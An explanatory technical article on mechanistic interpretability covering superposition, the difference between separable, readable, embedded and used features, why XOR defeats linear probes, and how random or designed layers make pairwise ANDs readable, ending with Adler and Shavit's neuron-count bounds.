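# Nonlinear computation in superposition and linearly readable XOR features

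## What does it mean to read a feature from a network, and why is XOR the hard case?

A neural network processes an input, such as a piece of text, in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers called the activation vector. Its designers fix the length of this list, d, which is 4096 in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta released in 2023. The numbers have no labels, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they stand for and what the network does with them. Much of this research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores a property of its input as a direction in the space of activation vectors, so that a weighted sum of the numbers can recover the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the phrase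 by December 2025, up from five at the end of 2022. Researchers have used weighted sums to recover gender, the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude of places and the state of an Othello board.

It is much less clear whether a weighted sum that works has found something the network itself uses. The logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, has turned out to be an awkward test case.

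### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, not of the network that processes it. "The text is in French" is a feature with two values, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A person's year of birth is a feature with a numerical value. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define the term the same way in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. This definition separates what is true of the text from how a particular network's activations relate to it.

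A network uses neurons to compute each activation vector from the previous one. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the earlier vector, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Most of the theory uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the layer could compute only weighted sums plus constants, which cannot produce an AND or an XOR.

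A vector of d numbers has room for only d perpendicular directions, but networks seem to need many more features than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. When one feature is read, the other active features add an error called interference. This error is tolerable because features are sparse. A given text is about very few of the things it could be about, so at most a small number s of features are active at once.

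*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest interesting case, three features in two dimensions. The features have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other. The activation vector is the sum of the arrows whose features are on. We read a feature by multiplying the activation vector by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adding the products. Each feature that is on adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 1/2 from each of the others.

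| Features on | Activation vector | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is ever on, applying a ReLU to each reading removes the −1/2s and recovers all three features exactly from two numbers. With two on, their readings drop to 1/2, but a threshold at 1/4 still separates on from off correctly. With all three on, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input, so no method can tell those two inputs apart.

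A weighted sum without the ReLU does worse, even when at most one feature is on. The three arrows add up to zero, so for any weighted sum plus a constant, the values on the three single-feature inputs must average to the value on the empty input. For feature 1, the correct values are 1, 0 and 0, which average to 1/3, but the correct value on the empty input is 0. The worst error is therefore at least 1/6, and multiplying the reading by 2/3 and adding 1/6 gives an error of exactly 1/6 on every input. The same kind of argument will settle the case of XOR.

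Interference is smaller when the vector has more dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at the order of √(s/d) for random directions, where s is the number of active features and d is the number of dimensions. With ten features active in a thousand dimensions, interference is about 0.1, against a signal of 1.

The weights that read a feature best need not point along the feature's own direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), which are far from perpendicular. The weights (1, −1) read "cat" perfectly, because they give 1 on the cat direction and 0 on the happy one. Garg and colleagues point out that the dot product of one feature's reading weights with the other feature's direction has to be small, but the two directions can overlap heavily.

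### Separable, readable, embedded, used

A report that a feature was found in a network can mean at least four things. A feature is *separable* if some linear probe tells its on cases from its off cases. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, using weights that a researcher fits on inputs with known labels. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines this weak sense by requiring the weighted sum to be smaller on every off case than on every on case, but the gap can be arbitrarily small.

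A feature is *readable* if some weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, lies within a small error ε of the feature's value on every input. Hänni and colleagues call such a feature "ε-linearly represented". If ε is below 1/2, a readable feature is also separable, with the threshold at 1/2. A separable feature need not be readable, because its weighted sum may be 0.499 when the feature is off and 0.501 when it is on, or may vary between 1 and 1000 when it is on.

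The difference matters for what the next layer can compute. Suppose features a and b are both readable to within 0.1, and the next layer adds the two readings. The total is above 1.8 when both features are on and below 1.2 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(total − 1) therefore gives more than 0.8 when both are on and less than 0.2 otherwise, so "a AND b" is readable at the next layer to within 0.2. Two neurons can remove the error: ReLU(total − 1.2) − ReLU(total − 1.8) is exactly 0.6 when both features are on and exactly 0 otherwise, and dividing by 0.6 gives an exact AND. This method works whenever ε is below 1/4, and the layer after that can use the result.

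Now suppose a and b are separable but meet no stronger condition. Hänni and colleagues give an example where the activation vectors fill a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Feature a is on when x₁ is above zero, and b is on when x₂ is above zero. Two inputs can both have x₂ = 1 while x₁ is a millionth above zero in one and a millionth below zero in the other. The AND is on for the first and off for the second. But a layer with fixed weights can increase the distance between two vectors by at most some finite factor, and the square contains such pairs arbitrarily close together. So no weighted sum of the next layer's neurons can be near 1 for the first input and near 0 for the second in every such pair. The AND is therefore not readable at the next layer, however wide that layer is.

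Hänni and colleagues also conclude that the AND is not even separable at the next layer, but their example does not show this. The expression ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both features are on. The theorem does hold if b is also on at x₂ = 0, because then no continuous function can put every on case of the AND above every off case. The difference matters little in practice, since a margin that shrinks to zero will not survive interference from other features.

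Separable and readable describe what someone can get out of an activation vector, while *embedded* describes how the vector is composed. A feature is embedded when the vector is a sum of directions, one of which belongs to the feature and is multiplied by its value. Garg and colleagues call this linear representation and distinguish it from linear accessibility, their name for readable. For example, the three features in the plane are all embedded, but none of them is even separable once all three can be on together. Readability is a stricter requirement than embedding and takes more dimensions.

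A feature can also be readable without having its own direction. For example, the count a + b can be read from the vector (a, b) by adding the two entries. The whole vector is already a times (1, 0) plus b times (0, 1), so the count needs no direction of its own. The same vector also equals (a + b) times (1, 0) plus b times (−1, 1), and in that description the count is embedded and a is not. Whether a feature is embedded therefore depends on the chosen list of features, which the activation vectors do not determine.

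The last of the four claims is that the network *uses* the feature, meaning that its later computation depends on the feature's direction. Establishing this requires an intervention, no matter how accurately the feature can be read. The researcher changes the activation vector along that direction mid-computation and observes the effect on the output.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this for year of birth in Llama-2-7B. They fitted a probe, a weighted sum that recovers the year from the activation vector at a person's name. Then they took two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, copied the value along the fitted direction from one to the other, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed accordingly. With the probe that had the lowest reading error, it did not. The mean squared error against the expected decade was 13.7, the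 same as with no intervention, while a direction optimised directly for its effect on the output reduced the error to 6.4.

Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, although they fitted 4096 weights to 8000 examples and held none out. They also tested a small transformer on every possible input up to eight symbols long, which left no sampling noise to overfit. The best-reading probe still had almost no effect on the output, and it lay at 89.8 degrees to the direction that did have one. The cause is ordinary least-squares fitting, which gives each independent direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. A direction along which the activations hardly vary therefore gets a very large weight for even a slight correlation, so the probe reads weak signals that later layers need not use.

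Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version of the gap in a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They broke the probe's direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations. Then they compared the components that weigh most in the probe with the components that the model's True/False answer is most sensitive to. The two lists overlapped by about 12 percent. Removing 16 components that were on both lists flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 that were only on the probe's list and 1 percent for 16 chosen at random. The probe-only components therefore had a small effect. The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes middle-layer activations in vision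 models that count objects. A probe recovers the count from these activations only poorly, although they influence the answer.

### Why a straight line cannot find XOR

Two embedded features a and b, each with its own direction, can be on or off in four combinations. If we ignore everything else, these combinations form the corners of a square, with a increasing to the right and b increasing upwards. Neither feature is on at the bottom left, only a is on at the bottom right, only b is on at the top left, and both are on at the top right. A linear probe draws a straight line across the square and classifies one side of it as "on".

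AND is on only at the top right. The line a + b = 3/2 separates that corner from the other three, so a probe can tell AND from not-AND even if no neuron has computed it. The same method works for features in superposition. Li and colleagues read the AND of two stored features by using the sum of their directions as the probe's weights. Without interference, the score is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two features are on, and the threshold is 3/2. Ten active features in a thousand dimensions would produce interference of about 0.14 for such a pair, which is seldom enough to push a score across the threshold, 1/2 away. OR works the same way with the threshold at 1/2.

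XOR is on at the bottom-right and top-left corners of the square and off at the other two, so the on corners lie on one diagonal and the off corners on the other. The diagonals cross at the center, where a probe's weighted sum equals both the average of its values at the two on corners and the average of its values at the two off corners. If both on corners scored above the threshold and both off corners below it, the sum at the center would have to be above and below the threshold at once. This is impossible, so no line can separate the on corners from the off corners.

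A linear probe that reads only a and b can still do fairly well on XOR. The line for OR is wrong only where both features are on, so it scores 75 percent if the four cases are equally common. No other line does better, so an XOR probe's accuracy is evidence of something beyond a and b only if it exceeds 75 percent. When the cases are not equally common, the baseline is 100 percent minus the share of the rarest case, because for each case there is a line that errs only there. Two independent features that are each on one time in twenty occur together one time in 400, so an OR probe scores 99.75 percent on their XOR. For sparse features, accuracy on XOR is therefore nearly uninformative unless the researcher has balanced the cases.

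A small transformer trained on records of Othello games, studied by Nanda and colleagues, is a real example. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes distinguished white stones from black with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when the probes distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's. A stone's colour is an XOR because the stone is white if exactly one of "this stone belongs to the current player" and "black is to move" is true. Someone who had tried only the colour probes could have concluded that the network does not store the board linearly. The similarity between 75 percent and the baseline is not strong evidence of a connection, because nobody balanced the cases in the Othello data.

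### The affine bound and the XOR identity

A threshold only has to put cases on the right side of a line. Readability asks for the value itself, and by that standard AND fails too. A weighted sum plus a constant is an affine function, f(a, b) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b. Take its values on the two off corners of XOR and subtract its values on the two on corners:

f(0,0) + f(1,1) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) = c₀ + (c₀ + c₁ + c₂) − (c₀ + c₂) − (c₀ + c₁) = 0.

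The terms on the left cancel for any choice of coefficients. Statisticians call the quantity on the left the interaction of a and b. For AND the interaction is 0 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and for XOR it is 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. Suppose an affine function stays within ε of the target at all four corners. The interaction adds and subtracts four values, so the function's interaction differs from the target's by at most 4ε. Since the affine function's interaction is zero, ε must be at least 1/4 for AND and at least 1/2 for XOR.

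| Function of a and b | Separable from a and b alone? | Interaction | Smallest error of an affine fit | A fit that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | yes | 1 | 1/4 | (a + b)/2 − 1/4 |
| OR | yes | −1 | 1/4 | (a + b)/2 + 1/4 |
| XOR | no | −2 | 1/2 | 1/2, always |

No affine fit to XOR does better than answering one half every time. AND is an intermediate case. A linear probe can separate its true and false cases using only the inputs, so finding a good AND probe doesn't show whether the network computes ANDs. But no affine function of the inputs approximates AND to within less than 1/4, so if a weighted sum of activations recovers AND that closely, it is a sign that a nonlinear step took place earlier in the network.

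Real activation vectors also carry other information about the text, so the argument has to use the average activation vector in each of the four cases. If the averages for "neither" and "both" add up to the same vector as the averages for "only a" and "only b", then no weighted sum reads XOR with an error below 1/2, and no linear probe separates it perfectly. So if XOR is readable, the presence of b must change what a contributes to the average activation vector.

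Very little is enough to bring this about, because XOR obeys a simple identity:

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

At the four corners the right-hand side gives 0, 1, 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. So if a, b and their AND are all readable, their XOR is readable too, by combining the three readings with weights 1, 1 and −2. Conversely, if a, b and their XOR are readable, so is their AND, which equals half of a + b − (a XOR b). *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a write-up of a small network trained to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs, makes the same connection and suggests it as a reason why XORs appear so often in linear representations.

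If the activation vector carries a and b, any other readable signal with a nonzero interaction can serve as the extra signal, not just an AND. On the four corners, any function of a and b is a constant, plus a multiple of a, plus a multiple of b, plus its interaction times the AND. Subtracting the constant and the multiples of a and b from the signal, then dividing by the interaction, gives the AND, and the identity then gives XOR. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a − b) is on only for "a without b". Its interaction is −1, and 2·ReLU(a − b) − a + b is exactly XOR.

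Almost any neuron can provide the interaction needed to read XOR. It needs a non-zero weight on each of the two features, and its input to the ReLU must be negative in some of the four cases and positive in others. With the four cases as the corners of a square, the smallest and largest inputs lie on the same diagonal. The ReLU raises the smallest input by more than it raises the two inputs on the other diagonal combined, so the interaction cannot be zero. A neuron with random weights meets these conditions quite often.

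Dividing by a small interaction also amplifies interference. If the signal's interaction is only 0.01, recovering XOR means multiplying the signal by 200, which multiplies any interference in it by 200 too. With an interaction this small, XOR is readable in principle but may be lost in the noise of a real activation vector.

The strong feature hypothesis holds that all or nearly all of a network's computation runs on linear features, each with one interpretable meaning. Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats this as much more speculative than the well-supported claim that some features are linear. If one stray neuron can make the XOR of two unrelated features readable, a network may contain many readable features that play no part in its computation. A successful probe would then be only weak evidence that it had found one of the features the hypothesis describes.

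## How can one layer compute more ANDs than it has neurons?

A single neuron can make the XOR of two features readable. A layer can do this for every pair of its features with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided that few features are on at once, and it can do so even with random weights. Using a separate neuron for each pair would require a number of neurons that grows with the square of the number of features.

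### One neuron per pair

The direct method gives every pair of features its own copy of the AND neuron from the previous section, ReLU(a + b − 1), which is correct when a and b are exactly 0 or 1. Since m features form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons. Each neuron has one clear meaning, but nearly all of them are inactive at any moment. For example, three active features form three pairs, so only three of the 499,500 neurons fire.

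A neuron with a hard threshold can apply the AND probe from the previous section directly to features in superposition. For random directions, Li and colleagues prove that a vector of about 8·s·log m dimensions is enough to compute the AND of every pair correctly at once with high probability, when m is very large compared with s. But this still takes one threshold neuron per pair, so the limit is the number of neurons rather than the space needed to store the features.

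The first sign that neurons could do better came from a small 2022 experiment in which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution takes two neurons per input. When the inputs were sparse, the network learned to share neurons among them. Shi and colleagues describe one way it did this. When a neuron that serves one input also raises an unrelated output, a second neuron pushes that output below zero, and the output's ReLU sets it to zero. Each output depended on only one input, so the experiment did not show whether a network could combine features this way.

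Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni took up this question in a 2024 forum post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, which they later expanded into a paper with Lawrence Chan. In their task, Universal AND, the input is a list of m binary features, at most s of which are on. The layer has d neurons, and for every pair of features some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs must equal the pair's AND to within ε. These weighted sums don't count towards the layer's size. *Compressed Computation* (2025) treats them as a stand-in for a linear probe or for later layers that need many of the ANDs. That paper also trained small networks on the task and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse one described below.

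### Sharing neurons between pairs

The construction connects each neuron to each feature at random, with probability p and weight 1. Every neuron has bias −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its connected features are on, in which case it outputs the number that are on minus one.

We can read a AND b by averaging the outputs of the pair's shared neurons, meaning those that connect to both a and b. There are three cases.

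If a and b are both on, every shared neuron has two active features, so it outputs at least 1, and more if it also connects to other active features. There are up to s − 2 of those, and each connects with probability p, so the reading averages about 1 + (s − 2)p.

If a is on and b is off, a shared neuron outputs the number of other active features it connects to. The reading should be 0, but it averages (s − 1)p.

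If neither feature is on, a shared neuron fires only if it connects to two other active features, so the reading is much smaller, at most about p²·s(s − 1)/2.

All of these errors are positive, so averaging over more neurons doesn't cancel them. A smaller p reduces them, but each pair shares only about p²d neurons, and if p is too small, some pairs share none. A wider layer can use a smaller p and keep the same number of shared neurons per pair, so the error falls as the layer grows.

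### A thousand features and ten thousand neurons

With m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each neuron connects to about 100 features, and each feature to about 1,000 neurons. Two features share about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 neurons. The features form 499,500 pairs, or about 50 per neuron, so each neuron helps compute about 50 × 100 = 5,000 different ANDs.

Now let exactly three features be on.

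| Case | Other features on | Average reading of a AND b | a + b − 2 × reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b both on | 1 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | −0.2 |
| one of them on | 2 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| neither on | 3 | 0.027 + 0.002 = 0.03 | −0.06 |

In the last row, a shared neuron connects to exactly two of the three active features with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and then it outputs 1. It connects to all three with probability 0.001, and then it outputs 2.

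These are averages, and individual readings vary around them because each uses only about 100 neurons. The standard deviation is about 0.03 with both features on and 0.04 with one on. With both on, the reading is never below 1. With one on, a threshold of 0.8 gives a wrong answer only if the reading reaches 0.8 by chance, and the probability that this happens anywhere is about one in a billion. So this threshold almost certainly gets all 499,500 ANDs right on all 166 million possible inputs with three features on.

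The layer does worse by the stricter standard of readability. With so many cases, the worst reading with one feature on will be nearly 0.6 instead of 0. The best affine function of a and b alone is off by only 1/4, so the layer is less accurate than that function in the worst case, although its typical reading is much better. A wider layer would fix the worst case.

The last column of the table gives the XOR, assuming that a and b are also available to the reader. The XOR is on only in the middle row, and a threshold of 0.3 separates that row's 0.6 from the −0.2 and −0.06 in the other two. Doubling the reading also doubles its scatter, so with one feature on, the result drops below 0.3 about once in a thousand cases. A lower threshold is safer because the two "off" rows can never rise above zero, and at 0.1 the error rate falls to less than one in a million.

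Only about 280 of the 10,000 neurons fire on such an input. About 270 connect to two of the three active features and output 1, and about 10 connect to all three and output 2. If each pair's direction has a 1 at every neuron connected to both features and a 0 elsewhere, the activation vector is nearly the sum of the three directions whose ANDs are true. It differs only at the 10 neurons connected to all three features, where the sum is 3 instead of 2. Two pairs with a feature in common overlap in about 10 of their 100 neurons, and two pairs with none in common overlap in about one. The 499,500 ANDs are therefore readable and also approximately embedded, in the previous section's sense, as nearly perpendicular directions in 10,000 dimensions.

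An equally good description of the same layer uses 10,000 counts, one per neuron, and it is exact. Each neuron counts how many of its 100 features are on beyond the first. No weight in the layer is specific to a particular pair of features. The ANDs of pairs appear only when someone chooses 100 neurons to average, so whether the layer "has" half a million AND features depends on what reads from it.

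### How the width grows

The average readings, including those with three features on, do not depend on the number of features m. With a million features, the same 10,000 neurons with the same p would serve 500 billion pairs with the same averages. A larger m matters only because having more pairs makes it more likely that one of them shares unusually few neurons. Among 500 billion pairs, the one with the fewest shared neurons would have about 40 instead of 100, and its readings would scatter more.

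The proof by Hänni and colleagues deals with bad luck by letting the number of shared neurons grow slowly with m. It sets p = log²m/√d, which gives these expected sizes:

| Set of neurons | Expected size |
|---|---|
| connected to one given feature | √d · log²m |
| connected to two given features | log⁴m |
| connected to three | log⁶m/√d |
| connected to four | log⁸m/d |

The forum post uses the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random choices falls far from its mean. The chance that a given pair's shared set misses its expected size by more than log³m is at most about 2·exp(−log²m/3). This chance shrinks faster than any power of m, while the number of pairs grows only as m², so for large m it is very unlikely that any pair's set misses by that much.

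The ratios of these sizes determine the errors. If at least one of the two features is on, the false contributions come from neurons that also connect to an active third feature, and the proof bounds the error by a multiple of s²·log²m/√d. If neither is on, they come from neurons with four connections, and the bound is s³·log⁴m/d. These bounds are roughly s times the averages above, because the proof assumes every misfiring neuron has its largest possible output. For fixed s, the paper rounds the total up to log⁴m/√d, which gives a width of d = log⁸m/ε² up to a constant. This width grows more slowly than any positive power of m, while the direct method's width grows as m².

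The formula is a poor guide to actual sizes. Shi and colleagues note that the eighth power of log₂m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. At m = 1,000 and d = 10,000, the prescribed connection probability p would be 0.48 (with natural logarithms), and the readout for a pair with only one feature on would be 0.95, almost as if both were on. The worked example succeeds only because it uses a much smaller p than the proof. If the hidden constant is 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1, the proven width is smaller than the number of pairs only above about 400,000 features.

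### Why a random layer also works

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, as in a network before training, and every bias is zero. The required width is again of order 1/ε², up to powers of log m.

The weights that read the AND of a and b depend only on the signs of each neuron's weights on a and b. The reading is the average output of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign minus the average output of those whose weights have opposite signs, with the difference multiplied by a constant.

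If b is off, a neuron's output doesn't depend on its weight for b. The sign of that weight is random, with equal chances of being positive or negative, and it determines which of the two groups the neuron falls into. Both groups therefore have the same average output, and the difference is zero. The same holds if a is off, or if both are.

If a and b are both on, the neuron adds its two weights together. The sum is large and positive or large and negative if the weights have the same sign, but stays near zero if they have opposite signs and partly cancel. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so neurons with same-sign weights have a higher average output. With weights of standard deviation 1 and no other features on, the average is 0.80 for same-sign neurons and 0.33 for opposite-sign neurons. Without the ReLU, both averages would be zero.

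The remaining error is sampling noise, which falls as 1/√d. An AND read from a random layer of 10,000 neurons with three features on has a typical error of about 0.06. The designed layer in the worked example has a similar scatter once a, b and a constant are used to remove its average errors, so designing the layer gains very little at this size. Neither layer is built for particular ANDs, and a probe for the AND of any two features would succeed on both. Hänni and colleagues suggest this as one reason probes find XORs in language models that have no apparent use for them.

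The detailed version of the theorem requires all activation vectors to have nearly the same length, which amounts to having the same number of features on each time. This matters because the difference between the two groups shrinks when more features are on, since the other features blur the sum. The difference is 0.47 with only a and b on and 0.34 with a third feature on, so a read-out that gives 1 with three features on gives about 1.4 with two. The paper also gives a small network that equalises the lengths first, which adds two layers. More active features also add noise, so the error grows roughly in proportion to s/√d.

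### ANDs of three or more features

The construction extends to ANDs of n features by changing the bias from −1 to −(n − 1), so that a neuron fires only when at least n of its features are on. The readout averages the neurons that connect to all n features. About pⁿd neurons do, so keeping the same number for larger n requires a larger p. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, p must rise from 0.1 for pairs to 0.215 for triples to keep 100 shared neurons.

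Denser connections cause more interference. Suppose a and b are on, c is off, and one unrelated feature is on. Any neuron connected to a, b and c then fires wrongly if it also connects to the unrelated feature, so the read-out for the AND of all three is 0.215 instead of 0. In general, the read-out error falls only as d^(−1/n), so halving it takes 2ⁿ times as many neurons. Hänni and colleagues give a width of order n/ε² for this case, but the connection probability in their proof sketch implies a width of order 1/εⁿ.

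ANDs of several sizes are enough for any logical function of a few features. For example, the statement "an odd number of a, b and c are on" equals

a + b + c − 2(ab + bc + ca) + 4abc,

where ab stands for a AND b. With one feature on the total is 1, with two on it is 2 − 2 = 0, and with all three on it is 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. A layer can set aside one group of neurons for pairs, another for triples and so on, and a single weighted sum then reads the whole function. The coefficients multiply the errors, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this is practical only for functions of very few features.

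### Inputs that are themselves in superposition

So far, each feature has had its own input to the layer. In a real network, the features arrive as overlapping directions in an activation vector of d numbers, and each neuron has to recover its features from that vector. It can do this with a weight vector equal to the sum of the directions of the features it connects to. Its input is then the number of those features that are on, plus interference from the overlap between directions.

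The interference comes mostly from features that are off. Each one reads as about ±√(s/d) instead of 0, and a neuron sums about p·m of these readings. Their signs are random, so the sum has size about √(p·m·s/d). The ReLU works only while this is well below 1. With p near 1/√d, the sum reaches that limit when m is about d^(3/2), so this version needs about m^(2/3) neurons.

The paper gives two widths for superposed inputs, and its appendix shows that they belong to different results. The theorem on superposed inputs gives about √m neurons, the width of one layer that makes all pairwise ANDs of m superposed features readable. The abstract gives about m^(2/3) neurons for computing all pairwise ANDs. That width comes from the error-correction layer and the deep circuits that depend on it, which the next subsection covers. Shi and colleagues also list the two widths as separate results.

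The paper's support for √m is thin. The appendix derives it in one sentence from a theorem about a chosen list of ANDs, and the interference count above suggests that the construction in the main proof sketch already fails below m^(2/3) neurons. But the argument about signs carries over almost unchanged to the random layer, because a random weight vector has a normally distributed dot product with any feature direction, whether or not the directions overlap. The paper concludes that if the same number of features is always on, a random layer of width d makes the ANDs of m superposed features readable to within about 1/√d, for m as large as any fixed power of d. Under that condition, √m neurons are more than enough.

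### Error correction between layers

A deep network can't build on ANDs that are merely readable by an outside observer, because a neuron in the next layer reads many features at once and adds up their errors. The observer reads one AND at a time and has to tolerate only the error in that reading. Errors also grow with depth. The neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) doubles the error in its inputs, so ten such layers multiply it by about a thousand. *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* traces the largest error in a related construction to a similar loop, in which signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer. The worst errors therefore first appear in layer two.

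Hänni and colleagues have each layer in a deep circuit compute only a chosen list of about m ANDs, because m²/2 new features would be too many for the next layer to take as input. They assign neurons only to the chosen pairs, giving each pair its own random set of neurons and connecting both of its features to that set.

Second, an error-correction layer follows each AND layer. It takes the same features in and puts the same features out, but with less interference, in three steps:

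1. Each feature is assigned a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, each with a random sign, +1 or −1.
2. Every neuron adds up the current readings of the features assigned to it, with those signs. Without errors, the total would be a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1.
3. A staircase function, which a handful of ReLUs can produce, rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. It is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so any accumulated error smaller than 1/3 disappears completely.

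The result is a clean copy of the features in a new set of directions. These directions also overlap slightly, so the copy has its own interference of about √(s/d), which does not depend on the noise in the input. A neuron gives the wrong output if its accumulated error exceeds 1/3 or if three or more active features share it, which is rare when s is small.

Step 2 limits the number of features. Each neuron adds up about m/√(sd) readings, so for a fixed s the error in its total grows with √m. Rounding can remove this error only if the incoming interference is below about d^(1/4)/√m. But no encoding in d dimensions has interference much below 1/√d. Both conditions can hold only if m is below about d^(3/2), so d must be at least about m^(2/3), as in the abstract.

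For example, suppose a layer has a million neurons and two million features, three of which are on. Each neuron adds up about 1,150 readings, each with an error of about 0.0017. If the errors have random signs, they add up to about 0.06, far below 1/3, so practically every neuron rounds correctly. With ten million features, the total error is about 0.13, and about one neuron in ninety rounds to the wrong number. Even at this width, the practical capacity is in the millions of features, far below d^(3/2), which is a billion.

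A network of depth 2L and width about m^(2/3)·s² can imitate a logical circuit of width m and depth L by alternating AND layers with error-correction layers. L can be as large as any fixed power of m. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit has at most s features on at every stage. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so it is less secure than the one-layer results. The scheme is also not the best possible. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts it with Adler and Shavit's construction in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), which thresholds after every stage and gets close to d² features.

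### Binary, sparse and asymptotic

All these results assume binary features. "The text is in French" roughly fits this assumption, but a year of birth does not. The rounding step in particular depends on every feature being exactly 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may also use multi-valued or continuous features.

Sparsity matters even more, and the construction quickly breaks without it. For the readings in the table, the interaction of a and b is 1.1 + 0.03 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.73, which is 0.9³. With s features on, it is 0.9ˢ. At s = 50 the readings are 5.8 with both on, 4.9 with one on and 4.0 with neither, and the interaction has fallen to 0.005. Nearly every neuron now has two or more active features, so the ReLU rarely outputs zero and the layer behaves like a weighted sum. The readings rise in nearly equal steps, as a + b does, and the AND has almost disappeared.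 Recovering XOR would mean multiplying the reading by about 400, which would also magnify its scatter of about 0.2. A smaller p restores the interaction, but a pair keeps 100 shared neurons only if the layer grows as 1/p². With p = 0.01 that means a million neurons. Hänni and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

The theorems are also asymptotic. They describe how the width grows as m becomes very large, and they leave out constant factors and powers of log m, which dominate at the sizes of existing networks. Direct calculation is a better guide at those sizes. With three active features and ten thousand neurons, half a million ANDs can be read from a layer that nobody designed, with a typical error of 0.06.

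## How many features can a layer compute, and how many can be read from it?

With a million input features, the 10,000 neurons of the worked example would let a Universal AND layer make the ANDs of all 500 billion pairs readable, and the width hardly has to grow as features are added. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, ICLR 2026) proves a much tighter limit in its setting: d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features, and computing m′ features takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons. Both results are correct because Adler and Shavit count the neurons a network needs to compute the particular ANDs that a task calls for, while a Universal AND layer makes every pair's AND readable without selecting among them.

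### The cost of choosing what to compute

Suppose a task is to compute the ANDs of m′ given pairs of input features in m′ numbered outputs. The same architecture must be able to perform every such task, with only its weights changing between tasks. Any two different tasks need different weights, because with the same weights the network would behave identically on both and get one of them wrong. The weights therefore need at least as many possible settings as there are tasks, so the number of bits they hold must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of tasks.

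A fixed list of m′ pairs can be assigned to the numbered outputs in m′! orders, so specifying the order alone takes log₂(m′!) bits, which is about m′(log₂ m′ − 1.44). For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs 2.3 million weights, as many as a square matrix connecting 1,520 neurons to 1,520 neurons. In general, d neurons feeding d neurons have d² weights, which must hold about m′ log m′ bits, so d must be at least about √(m′ log m′).

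The argument holds for any activation function and any wiring, and it barely depends on the network computing AND. Adler and Shavit get the same bound for a network that only reorders m features.

They also extend the bound to networks that make mistakes. If the list covers only a small share of all pairs, a random pair of active features is rarely on it, so a network that always outputs zeros is right nearly every time. The proof therefore counts errors only on the m′ inputs that turn on exactly one listed pair, each of which should produce a 1 in one particular output. As long as the network gets fewer than half of these inputs wrong, there is a large set of tasks that differ on enough of them to stay distinguishable despite the errors. Error-correcting codes rely on the same idea. With 10 percent of these inputs wrong, the requirement for a million ANDs falls only from 18.5 million bits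 to 14.5 million.

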